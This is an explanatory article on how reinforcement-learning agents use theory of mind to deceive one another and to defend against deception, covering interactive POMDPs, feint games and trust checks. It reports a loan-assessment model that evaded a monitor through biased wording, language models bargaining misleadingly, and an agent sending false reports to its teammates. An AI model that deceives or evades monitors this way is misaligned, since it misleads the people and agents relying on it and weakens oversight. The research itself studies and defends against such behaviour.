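# Theory of Mind as a Defence Against Deception Among Reinforcement-Learning Agents, and Where It Fails

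## How agents model one another, and what counts as deception

Theory of mind is an agent's ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to another agent and use them to predict its behaviour. The term comes from psychology, but computer scientists have built versions of the ability into software agents, including reinforcement learners. An agent deceives when it behaves in a certain way because that behaviour gives another agent a false belief that benefits the deceiver. Theory of mind can help defend against this. A potential victim that models the deceiver's goals can sometimes recognise what the deceiver stands to gain and refuse to act on its signal, message or claimed role. The protection is partial, because the deceiver can use the same ability to work out which actions will mislead.

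### Two agents and two doors

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. At each step the agent is in some state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, given what it has observed or believes. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase its total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) explains that a second learner makes past experience a less reliable guide, because what happens next depends on both agents' actions and the other agent's policy changes as it learns.

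The tiger game is a standard toy problem of this kind. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a prize with a reward of 10 and the other a tiger with a reward of −100. The agent can also listen, which has a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. It observes the state only partially, so it must act on a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. If the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for each side and hears a growl from the left, its belief that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door would then earn 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, so it does better to listen again. A second growl from the left raises the belief to 0.97, and opening the right-hand door would then earn about 6.7 on average.

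*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) adds a second agent in front of the same doors. Each agent collects its own rewards, but whenever either opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and earlier growls no longer help locate it. The agents also hear doors creak, with 90% accuracy. An agent could treat its neighbour as noise, for example by assuming that it opens each door with probability 0.1 at every step. The second growl then raises the agent's belief about the tiger's location only to about 0.95. The agent also never revises this assumption, however long the two play. To predict its neighbour better, the agent has to model what the neighbour knows and wants.

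### Depth of mentalising

Such questions nest, since the neighbour may be asking the same thing. Depth of mentalising counts the layers of "I think that you think" that an agent can represent. In the numbering of Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, a level −1 agent only reacts and treats the actions of others as part of the environment. A level 0 agent models others as level −1: it forms beliefs about what they want, but assumes that they have no beliefs about it. A level 1 agent models others as level 0, and can therefore predict how its own actions will change their beliefs about it. Planned deception needs that last ability. (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi start their count at 0, so their level 1 is level 0 here.)

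An agent can choose the wrong depth at which to model its partner, or reason badly at the depth it has chosen. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, separate these steps and point out that tests of language models almost exclusively examine the reasoning. An agent may draw every inference correctly and still misjudge how far its partner thinks ahead. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, defines theory of mind more broadly, as learning a mapping from agents to models that yield any sort of insight about them, including their emotions, but most formal work on deception uses only beliefs and goals.

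### The interactive POMDP

The single-agent tiger game is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP consists of states, actions and observations, with probabilities for how actions change the state and what the agent then observes, and a reward for each action in each state. The interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi first published in 2005, replaces each state with an interactive state, which pairs a physical state (tiger left or tiger right) with a model of the other agent.

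The richest kind of model is a type, which is a complete hypothesis about the other agent. It combines that agent's current belief with what the framework calls a frame: its possible actions and observations, how it thinks the world responds, its rewards and how it adds them up over time. In the tiger game, the neighbour's type includes how well it hears, how much it values the prize and how likely it thinks the tiger is to be on the left. An agent can also consider cruder models alongside types, such as one in which the other agent picks every action with equal probability.

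The agents are assumed to be unable to inspect or directly change each other's models. An agent can therefore alter another's belief only by changing something the other will observe, which still gives it many opportunities to deceive.

After acting and observing, the agent updates its belief as follows.

1. For each type the other agent might have, it solves that type's own decision problem and so predicts its action.
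2. It works out how the physical state would change under both agents' actions.
3. It works out what the other agent would then have observed, and updates the belief inside the model accordingly.
4. It weights each resulting combination by how well it predicts the agent's own observation, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

In symbols, with $s$ for the physical state, $\theta$ for the other agent's type, $a_i$ and $a_j$ for the two actions, $o_i$ for the agent's own observation and primes for the values one step later:

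$$b'(s',\theta') \propto \sum_{s,\theta} b(s,\theta) \sum_{a_j} P(a_j \mid \theta)\, T(s' \mid s,a_i,a_j)\, O(o_i \mid s',a_i,a_j)\, P(\theta' \mid \theta,a_i,a_j,s')$$

An agent has no idea where the tiger is and knows that its neighbour has none either, so the neighbour will certainly listen. The agent listens too, hears a growl from the left and no creak, and now puts the tiger on the left with probability 0.85. It also believes with probability 0.745 that the neighbour heard a growl from the left and reached 0.85 too. Otherwise, the neighbour now puts the tiger on the left with probability 0.15.

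The agent then plans by choosing the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over what the other agent might do, plus the discounted value of the beliefs it expects to hold afterwards:

$$U(b) = \max_{a_i} \Big[ \sum_{s,\theta} b(s,\theta) \sum_{a_j} P(a_j \mid \theta)\, R(s,a_i,a_j) + \gamma \sum_{o_i} P(o_i \mid a_i,b)\, U(b'_{o_i}) \Big]$$

An agent gains nothing from modelling its neighbour when only one move remains, because there is no later decision to inform. It does gain over three moves. In one case that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi work through, the agent predicts with two moves left that its neighbour will listen with probability 0.966, rather than the fixed 0.8 of the noise assumption, so it can put more trust in what it has heard.

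Nested modelling takes a lot of computation. If an agent considers $M$ models at each of $l$ layers, it has to solve on the order of $M^l$ ordinary POMDPs, and over an unlimited horizon the problem is undecidable, so in practice people use approximations. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) represents the nested beliefs by random samples at each layer, which reduces the computation needed to track beliefs but not the number of possible policies. *AutoToM* (2025), a more recent system for inferring mental states, samples a single state per layer.

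### One update, and how a hostile agent exploits it

The likelihood $P(a_j \mid \theta)$ does much of the work in this scheme, and it is also the weak point. Suppose an agent meets a stranger that is either friendly or hostile, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. It believes that friendly agents share a resource in 80% of encounters and hostile ones in 20%. The stranger shares. By Bayes' rule,

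$$P(\text{friendly} \mid \text{shares}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8$$

The figures 0.8 and 0.2 come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent wants from what it does, assuming that the agent acts to get what it wants. Alon and colleagues assume that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value to the agent divided by a "temperature", which sets how erratic the agent is. An agent choosing between sharing and keeping then shares 80% of the time if it values sharing more by about 1.39 times the temperature, and 20% of the time if it values keeping more by the same margin. Their level 0 agents infer goals using Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior for each possible set of goals by the probability of the observed action under those goals.

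The 0.2 probability assumes that a hostile agent does not care what the observer concludes. A hostile agent that gains when others take it for a friend may share every time. An observer that still uses 0.2 then moves further from the truth with each observation, as its belief that the stranger is friendly rises from 0.8 after one act of sharing to 0.94 after two and 0.98 after three. Using the hostile agent's real probability of sharing, which is 1, gives 0.44 after one act and 0.34 after three, so sharing is now weak evidence of hostility. The error comes from the observer's assumptions and not from Bayes' rule, because a level 0 observer has no hypothesis under which a hostile agent shares in order to change the observer's mind.

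Masquerade is deception by behaving like a different type of agent. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) give a simple example in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It defends or retreats, and a target then decides whether to attack, having seen the move but not the signaller's strength. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one, and nothing otherwise. The signaller earns 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium, both types defend, and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller earns 2 by defending and would earn 1 by retreating. Unlike the observer in the sharing example, this target has the correct probabilities, but it still spares every weak signaller because both types defend.

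### What counts as deception

Researchers do not share one definition of deception, and many offer none. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games found that 39% gave no formal definition.

Alon and colleagues set three conditions for deception. The deceiver's policy must earn it at least as much as any other policy would. The policy must also create a false belief, meaning that for some stretch of the interaction, the victim considers another type at least as likely as the deceiver's true one. Finally, it must reduce the victim's reward. Ideally, one would measure that loss against the choice of an agent with enough depth to see through the bluff. The victim can never observe this comparison, so Alon and colleagues instead use the gap between the reward it receives and the reward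 it expected.

The weak signaller who defends meets all three conditions. It earns 2 instead of 1, the target believes it is strong with probability 0.9, and the target expects a reward of 0.9 but gets 0. The example also shows a limit of the expected-reward measure. Across many games, the target's expectation is correct on average because strong signallers make up the shortfall, so a target that tracked only its average reward would never notice a problem.

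In *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) define deception as the intention to make another agent believe something that the deceiver itself believes false, in pursuit of some further goal. They define successful deception separately. The deceiver must also have a theory of its target's mind. If a false belief arises without one, they attribute it to something like chance and do not call it deception. Alon and colleagues write that a deceptive policy "knowingly" installs the false belief, but none of their formulas tests for knowledge, which matters for trained agents.

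| Behaviour of a trained agent | Three conditions of Alon and colleagues | Intention, after Sarkadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simulates its opponent, bluffs, and profits at the opponent's expense | Counts | Counts |
| Plans the same bluff, but the opponent sees through it | Does not count | Counts, as a failed attempt |
| Bluffs profitably from habit, because bluffing paid in training | Counts, by the formulas | Does not count |
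| Misleads another agent on purpose, at no cost to it | Does not count | Counts, if it serves a further goal |
| Passes on an error that it takes to be true | Counts only if the error pays the agent and costs the other | Does not count |

Habitual bluffs are hard to classify, since reinforcement learning rewards whatever works and may leave no trace of a plan. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model trained to assess loan applications under a reward biased towards certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. That could be a scheme to conceal information or a reflex that training happened to reinforce. Smith and colleagues lean towards the reflex, but think only further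 investigation could settle it. They suggest changing what the target believes and seeing whether the behaviour changes. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit and isn't trying to influence what the owner believes.

Sahbane and colleagues show that a definition can require intention without examining the agent's internal workings. They hold the target's decision fixed and ask what the signaller would do. If the target were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and get a payoff of 3, so in the real game it defends in order to prevent the attack. On this test, a policy learned by simple trial and error can count as intentional. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, drop intention altogether. They ask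 whether a signal leads the receiver to a belief at odds with the signaller's own, whether the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and whether the signaller stands to benefit, even if the receiver loses nothing. To exclude honest errors, they look for a pattern that recurs, becomes more likely as its benefit to the signaller grows, and demonstrably changes what the receiver does.

The dispute matters less to a defender than to someone assigning blame, since a habitual bluff does as much harm as a calculated one. But it affects what the defender should expect next. A deceiver that models its victim can change tactics as soon as the victim grows suspicious, while a habit tends to persist until further training removes it.

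Deception also varies in how it reaches the victim. An agent can deceive through its actions, like the buyer in an example from Alon and colleagues who feigns interest in one item so that the seller will offer the item he wants for less. It can deceive through messages, by stating falsehoods or leaving things out. This works best on a listener like the one modelled in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), which takes any stated fact as almost certainly true. An agent can also hide its role, as the secret saboteurs do in the game *Among Us*. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats deception in that game as an action that shifts other players' beliefs and votes. Finally, an agent can influence how the victim learns, for example by rewarding it for habits that harm it, a risk that Chelărescu raises for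 agents able to reward one another. Opponent shaping, which means choosing actions for their effect on how another agent learns, can serve the same end. The interactive POMDP covers actions, messages and hidden roles, which all reach the victim as observations. But it assumes that no agent can change another's model. Direct tampering with how the victim learns breaks that assumption, so a defender that relies on the framework has no hypothesis for it.

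## Discounting signals that a deceiver would choose to send

An agent that knows what a deceiver wants it to believe can protect itself without detecting a lie. It estimates how likely a deceiver would be to send the signal it received, and gives less weight to signals that a deceiver would send anyway. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) analyses this defence in a shopping game small enough to follow move by move. The game is an interactive POMDP in which one buyer and one seller meet only once.

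### The shop

The buyer enters a T-shaped shop with an apple at the end of one arm and an orange at the end of the other.

1. The buyer walks to one fruit and eats it. It gains the fruit's value to it and loses 1 for every step.
2. The seller, who has watched the walk and knows both distances but not the buyer's values, sets a price for each fruit.
3. The buyer must now buy one of the two fruits, and gains its value minus its price.

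A buyer that walks to fruit $i_1$ and later buys fruit $i_3$ earns $r(i_1)-d(i_1)+r(i_3)-m(i_3)$, where $r$ is value, $d$ is distance and $m$ is price, and the seller earns $m(i_3)$. The values of the two fruits add up to 10, as do the distances and the prices, so raising the price of the apple lowers the price of the orange. The seller wants the high price on the fruit that the buyer prefers, and the buyer gains if the seller puts it on the other fruit. At the start, the seller considers every value of the apple from 0 to 10 equally likely.

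### Taking the walk at face value

The level −1 buyer ignores the seller and treats each stage separately. Because of the totals of 10, the apple's advantage over the orange in the first stage comes to $2(r-d)$, where $r$ and $d$ are now the apple's value and distance. The buyer therefore favours the apple whenever it is worth more than the walk. It makes occasional mistakes, so it chooses the apple with probability

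$$P_{-1}(\text{apple}\mid r,d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta(r-d)}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes.

The level 0 seller applies inverse reinforcement learning to this buyer. If the buyer walks 8 steps to the apple, the seller infers that the apple is worth at least about 8 to the buyer and prices it just below that.

Prices are easier to work out for a buyer that makes no mistakes. If such a buyer walks $d$ steps to the apple, the seller knows the apple's value lies between $d$ and 10. If the seller then charges $m$ for the apple, the buyer buys it with probability $(10-m)/(10-d)$ and otherwise buys the orange for $10-m$. The seller's expected revenue, $(10-m)(2m-d)/(10-d)$, is highest at $m=5+d/4$. For walks of more than 6⅔ steps, the seller does better to charge $d$, which the buyer will certainly pay. The prices and earnings below come from this simplified version because Alon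 and colleagues report policies, prices and measures of information but no earnings.

### When a feint is worth the walk

The level 1 buyer simulates the level 0 seller. For each fruit it might walk to, it works out what the seller would conclude and charge, and adds the result to the value of the walk:

$$Q_1(i_1)=r(i_1)-d(i_1)+\mathbb{E}\big[r(i_3)-m_0^*(i_3,i_1)\big]$$

Here $m_0^*(i_3,i_1)$ is the price the level 0 seller would put on fruit $i_3$ after seeing a walk to $i_1$. The buyer misleads the seller only when doing so raises its own total, because the formula does not reward deception itself.

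Suppose the buyer values the orange at 7 and the apple at 3, as in an example from *Mind Games*, Dayan's lecture slides on the same game. If the apple is 4 steps away and the orange is 6, an honest walk to the orange earns the buyer 7 − 6 = 1. The seller then charges 6.50 for the orange, leaving the buyer another 0.50 and a total of 1.50. If the buyer walks to the apple instead, it earns 3 − 4 = −1. But the seller then charges 6 for the apple and only 4 for the orange, so the buyer makes 3 on the orange and finishes with 2.

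| Steps to apple / orange | Orange price after walk to orange | Buyer's total | Orange price after walk to apple | Buyer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 8 | 8.00 | 0.00 | 4.50 | 3.50 |
| 3.5 / 6.5 | 6.63 | 0.88 | 4.13 | 2.38 |
| 4 / 6 | 6.50 | 1.50 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 / 5 | 6.25 | 2.75 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 7 / 3 | 5.75 | 5.25 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

The feint is worthwhile when the apple is between 3 and 4.25 steps away. If the apple is closer, even the level −1 buyer would go to it, because the orange is too far away to be worth the trip. If the apple is farther, the detour outweighs the discount on the orange.

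The simulated buyers in Alon and colleagues' study behave in much the same way, although they do make mistakes. When the apple is at most about 2 steps away, the level 1 buyer walks to it regardless of its value. When the apple is 7 steps away, the level 1 buyer favours it only if the apple is worth about 7.5 or more to that buyer, whereas the threshold for a level −1 buyer is 7. Holding back like this makes the seller underestimate how much the buyer likes apples.

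### Scepticism as inference

The level 2 seller expects the feint. It starts from the same prior $p(r)$ as the level 0 seller and uses the same rule to update it:

$$\text{Level 0: } p_0(r\mid a_1)\propto P_{-1}(a_1\mid r,d)\,p(r)$$

$$\text{Level 2: } p_2(r\mid a_1)\propto P_{1}(a_1\mid r,d)\,p(r)$$

Only the assumed buyer policy changes. The seller's scepticism comes entirely from the likelihood, the same part of Bayes' rule that made a hostile agent look friendly in the earlier sharing example. The seller has no separate trust score or rule for being suspicious.

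When the apple is 4 steps away, a level −1 buyer walks to it if it values the apple above 4, while a level 1 buyer does so if it values the apple above 2.75. A level 2 seller that sees the buyer walk to the apple therefore concludes only that the buyer values it between 2.75 and 10. The seller charges 5.69 for the apple instead of 6, which raises the price of the orange from 4 to 4.31, so a buyer that feinted towards the apple gets a smaller discount on the orange.

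The level 2 seller treats a walk to the orange as stronger evidence of the buyer's preference than a trusting seller would. Buyers with a mild preference for the orange would have feinted, so a buyer that goes there openly must value it at 7.25 or more. The seller therefore charges 7.25, whereas the level 0 seller would charge 6.50. Scepticism in this sense means reinterpreting each signal by considering who would send it, which makes some signals more convincing.

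With the apple only 1 step away, every level 1 buyer walks to it, so the choice doesn't reveal which fruit the buyer prefers. The seller therefore keeps its belief unchanged and charges 5 for each fruit. Alon and colleagues find the same pattern in their simulations. Their level 2 seller disregards the buyer's choice when the chosen fruit is very close, which they compare to "deliberate ignorance", or choosing not to use information one has. As the walk gets longer, the seller raises the price, but by less than the distance would suggest. It treats a walk to the farther fruit as strong evidence of a real preference.

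### Planning around a sceptic

The level 3 buyer simulates the level 2 seller in turn, but finds few ways to exploit it. Suppose again that the buyer has values of 7 and 3, and that the apple is 4 steps away. If the buyer walks honestly to the orange, the sceptical seller prices the orange at 7.25, so the buyer settles for the apple at 2.75 and finishes with 1.25. If it feints, it finishes with 1.69, so it still feints, though it would have made 2 from a trusting seller. Dayan calls this buyer the "cornered hacker". In Alon and colleagues' simulations, it behaves much like the level 1 buyer, with a few small extra ruses when the fruits are about equally far away.

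The table below gives earnings averaged over all possible buyers when the apple is 4 steps away. The last column shows how much the walk reveals about the buyer's values.

| Buyer | Seller | Buyer earns | Seller earns | Information in the walk (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level −1 | Level 0 | 4.23 | 5.65 | 0.97 |
| Level 1 | Level 0 | 4.36 | 5.49 | 0.85 |
| Level 1 | Level 2 | 4.18 | 5.71 | 0.85 |
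| Level 3 | Level 2 | 4.19 | 5.65 | 0.82 |
| Level −1 | Level 2 | 4.13 | 5.52 | 0.97 |

A buyer's feinting costs a trusting seller 0.16 on average. A sceptical seller more than recovers this loss, partly because the level 1 buyer has planned for a trusting one. When the buyer plans for a sceptical seller instead, the seller's earnings fall to about what it would earn by trusting honest buyers. The sums are small because the two fruits' prices must add up to 10, which limits what either side can gain. Alon and colleagues suggest that deeper reasoning brings diminishing returns, at least in settings like theirs, although *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* reports that deception can lead whole societies of agents to develop deeper reasoning.

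### How much a choice gives away

The bits in the last column are mutual information, which is the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(r;a_1)=H(r)-H(r\mid a_1)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A choice between two fruits can carry at most 1 bit. A level −1 buyer's walk carries the full bit when the fruits are equally distant, because the buyer goes to the one it prefers. When the apple is 1 step away, the same buyer's walk carries 0.47 bits, because almost all such buyers go to the apple. A level 1 buyer's walk carries no information at that distance.

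In the simulations, too, the level 1 buyer reveals much less than the level −1 buyer, especially when one fruit is close. The level 3 buyer reveals slightly less still at some distances. At distances of 3 to 7 steps, the amount it reveals tends to rise where the level 1 buyer's falls, and vice versa. Alon and colleagues interpret this as the level 3 buyer hiding information where the sceptical seller would otherwise learn most.

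An agent can also learn to hide its goal without modelling anyone. In *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) trained an agent whose reward included a term for the mutual information between its goal and its actions. The agent learned to reveal its goal to an observer when the term had a positive weight, and to hide it when the weight was negative. If the mutual information reaches zero, no observer can guess the goal from the agent's actions better than chance. Alon and colleagues use information only as a measurement and do not add it to the reward, so the hiding they observe comes from planning for profit.

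Mutual information measures concealment, which is only part of deception. A buyer that picked its fruit by tossing a coin would also score zero, but it would mislead only a seller that thought the choice meant something. Alon and colleagues therefore add two measures based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The first compares the seller's beliefs before and after the walk. When the apple is 1 step away, a walk to it shifts the level 0 seller's belief by 0.15 bits, even though a level 1 buyer's walk there contains no information. The same walk does not change the level 2 seller's belief. The second compares the policy the seller assumes with the one the buyer follows. This difference is large when a level 1 buyer meets a level 0 seller and much smaller when a level 3 buyer meets a level 2 seller.

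### What the seller has to know

The level 2 seller protects itself only if it has guessed the buyer's level correctly. When it meets a level −1 buyer, it wrongly treats the buyer's honest walk as strategic and earns 5.52, compared with the 5.65 a trusting seller would have earned. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* describes this kind of loss from excess caution.

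Some artificial buyers do seem as open as level −1. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had a language model shop for headphones on behalf of a described customer, such as a graduate student or a consultant who travels a lot. Another model read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay. Its estimates rose by $1.00 for every $1 increase in the true figure, although the shopper's instructions contained no budget. When the shopper instead had a budget and an order to keep it secret, the estimates rose by only $0.21. The shoppers given only a description revealed the customer's limit by asking the questions such a customer would ask, so a seller has little reason to be sceptical of them.

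A seller that learned to model buyers from one provider's agents could also easily misread another's. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had language models bargain with each other using the same prompts. Buyers based on Alibaba's Qwen models took 70% of the gains on average against Qwen sellers, while buyers based on OpenAI's models took 40% against OpenAI sellers.

A seller that can't tell which kind of buyer it faces could sensibly put a probability on each, but this can still leave it badly off. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) studies a seller that offers an item twice to a buyer whose value for it lies anywhere between 0 and 1. Naive buyers accept any price below their value. Sophisticated buyers may refuse the first offer to make the seller think they value the item less and lower the second price. The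 seller knows the proportion of each and reasons correctly throughout. Over the two rounds, it earns 0.57 if all buyers are naive and 0.45 if all are sophisticated, but it earns least, about 0.44, when about 63% are sophisticated. A sophisticated buyer's refusal is more believable in a mixed population because it might have come from a naive buyer who really does value the item below the price.

If this seller could have committed to charging 0.5 in both rounds whatever the buyer did, it would have earned 0.50. Once the share of sophisticated buyers passes a certain level, a seller earns more by ignoring the evidence than by interpreting it correctly. This result depends on the relationship being short. With unlimited rounds, Patel and colleagues find plausible equilibria in which the seller does almost as well as if it could commit, even when very few buyers are naive.

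Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show why commitment helps. In their model, people distort data in proportion to the weight a decision-maker puts on the data. They illustrate this with a decision-maker that begins with a weight of 1, discovers the distortion, and keeps correcting until it settles at 0.7, the weight that the distorted data justify. It would do better at 0.6, because people would distort less and the data would become more reliable. But staying at 0.6 is difficult, because the more reliable data would then justify a weight of 0.75. The level 2 seller takes the buyer's feints as given and never considers that a different pricing rule might make them less worthwhile.

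The seller also needs to know how much effort the signal took. It can tell an easy feint from a hard one only because it sees both distances. If it thought the apple was 4 steps away when it was really 1, it would charge 5.69 for the apple because of a walk that every buyer would have made. In many real settings, the observer sees the action but has to guess the effort or money behind it.

Finally, a seller that ignores the buyer's signal must set prices from its prior alone. Charging 5 for each fruit makes sense if all values are equally likely. If nearly all customers valued the orange at 7, the seller could charge close to 7 for it, and would lose almost 2 per sale by charging 5.

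Relying on a prior can nevertheless work well. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five language models bargained over groceries, with each model playing both sides. In some games one side knew both sides' limits, while the other knew only the range in which its opponent's limit lay. A judge model rated the informed side's statements as mostly misleading and the uninformed side as somewhat too trusting. Yet the uninformed side got the better deals. It bargained from the favourable end of the range it had been given, so in about two thirds of games its opening offer was beyond the other side's true limit. It also benefited from opponents who conceded more than they needed to. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to maximise its profit as a seller, the model became less honest, and in one set-up it pushed the average price above the most that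 the buyer should have paid.

### What honest buyers lose

A seller's scepticism reduces what honest buyers earn. In the shop with the apple 4 steps away, a level −1 buyer earns 4.23 on average from a trusting seller and 4.13 from a sceptical one. A buyer that values the orange at 7 and the apple at 3, and walks openly to the orange, earns 1.25 instead of 1.50 because the sceptical seller takes this as a sign of an even stronger preference. A buyer that really does prefer the apple gains a little, because the seller no longer fully believes it and charges 5.69 rather than 6.

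Requiring people to prove that they deserve something can burden those who are honest. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, consider an institution, such as a lender, that accepts or rejects people who can pay to improve how they look on paper. The institution can keep out some undeserving applicants by raising its threshold. Milli and colleagues define the social burden as the average cost that deserving people would have to pay to be accepted. Assuming that looking like a better prospect always costs more, they prove that any threshold more accurate than the one that ignores gaming, including the most accurate one, increases this burden. They also find that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate.

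## Checking messages against behaviour

The seller in the shop learns something from the buyer's walk because walking takes effort. Messages between software agents usually take no effort to send, so a false one is as easy to send as a true one. But a receiver can often watch what the sender does next. If an agent reports unexplored ground to its east and then heads west, its teammates have a reason to doubt the report.

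### A team member that starts working for itself

Agents in a cooperative team can learn their own way of communicating. Each agent's neural network encodes what the agent sees as a list of numbers, which it sends to nearby agents. Training adjusts both the encoding and how the other agents use it, so the numbers come to carry whatever information helps the team. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok studied what happens when one member of such a team begins to pursue only its own reward.

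Blumenkamp and Prorok's agents move around a grid and see only their immediate surroundings. A graph neural network combines the messages that reach each agent along its links to others, including some relayed messages, and the agent then chooses its move. The researchers first trained the whole team to maximise the sum of its members' rewards. They then replaced one member with a self-interested agent and trained only that agent, keeping the team's policy fixed. Finally, they let the team resume training with the self-interested agent present.

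The self-interested agent, $n$, learns by following this gradient:

$$g^n=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \nabla_{\theta_n}\log\pi^j(a^j\mid z)\,A^n(s)\Big]$$

Here $\theta_n$ is agent $n$'s network parameters, $\pi^j(a^j\mid z)$ is the probability that agent $j$ takes action $a^j$ given everyone's observations, and $A^n$ measures how much better than expected the outcome is for agent $n$. The sum runs over all agents because the teammates' actions depend on agent $n$'s messages. If a teammate's action turns out well for agent $n$, training adjusts agent $n$'s messages to make that action more likely, and the reward has no term for lying or harming anyone.

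Blumenkamp and Prorok used three tasks. In coverage, six agents earn a reward for each cell they are the first to enter. Split coverage is the same, except that only cells in the right-hand part of the map count. In path planning, each of sixteen agents earns a reward for every step it spends at its own goal, and no two agents can occupy the same cell. The table shows the average return per agent over 100 episodes, with the self-interested agent's messages switched off, switched on, and switched on after the team had retrained.

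| Task | Team member: off | Team member: on | Team member: retrained | Self-interested agent: off | Self-interested agent: on | Self-interested agent: team retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

Being able to send messages raised the self-interested agent's return by 128%, 229% and 112% in the three tasks. In split coverage, it gained almost exactly what the others lost, since the six agents together earned about 265 whether or not it could send messages. In path planning, it earned 20 more, while its fifteen teammates together earned about 287 less. In all three tasks, the misled teammates earned less than members of a fully cooperative team that never communicated.

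Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network, using only messages from cooperative agents, to reconstruct an agent's observation from its message. In the coverage task, the reconstructions scored 0.82 for cooperative agents and 0.29 for the self-interested one, where 1 is perfect. The self-interested agent's messages also distorted its teammates' internal estimates of which cells the team had covered, so they worked as false reports. The low score alone would not show this, because the agent could have been using an unfamiliar code. When the agents did not compete for the same cells, letting the self-interested agent communicate made no difference.

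Retraining returned the team to roughly its original performance and left the self-interested agent worse off than if it had never sent a message. But the team needed millions of further training steps alongside the deceiver. A team that first meets a deceiver after deployment needs a defence that works immediately.

### Comparing a sender's actions with its report

*A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023) proposes a check that needs no further training. The receiver works out what it would have done in the sender's place. If the sender's behaviour doesn't fit its report, the receiver starts to ignore its messages.

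1. The sender, $j$, transmits its observation, $s_j$, in a form that the receiver can read.
2. The receiver, $i$, feeds $s_j$ into its own policy to find the action it would have taken, $\pi_i(s_j)$.
3. The receiver watches the sender's actual action, $\pi_j(s_j)$.
4. The receiver uses its value function, which estimates the reward to expect from an action, to calculate how much worse the sender's choice looks.
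5. If this loss exceeds a threshold, $\rho$, the receiver counts the action as inconsistent with the report. Otherwise, it counts the action as consistent.
6. The receiver raises or lowers its trust in the sender, and uses that trust as the probability of accepting the sender's messages.

The loss in the fourth step is

$$\hat\rho=\hat V\big(s_j,\pi_i(s_j)\big)-\hat V\big(s_j,\pi_j(s_j)\big)$$

Suppose the sender reports ten unvisited cells to its east and none to its west. The receiver would have gone east, which has a value of 10 under its value function. The sender goes west, which has a value of only 6. The loss of 4 exceeds a threshold of 1, so the receiver counts the move as inconsistent with the message.

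Trust starts at 1, because the receiver has no evidence against anyone. If the sender's action matches the one the receiver would have taken, trust rises by $s\times c/t$, where $c$ is the number of consistent actions so far, $t$ is the time step and $s$ sets the speed of learning. If the action doesn't match, trust falls by $s\times d/t$, where $d$ is the number of inconsistent actions. Piazza and Behzadan used a multiplier of 3.7. If the move to the west comes at step 10, after nine consistent actions, trust falls to

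$$1-3.7\times\tfrac{1}{10}=0.63$$

A second inconsistent move at step 11 would lower trust by another 0.67, to slightly below zero. The published algorithm includes no rule for this case, but trust is a probability, so it has to stay between 0 and 1.

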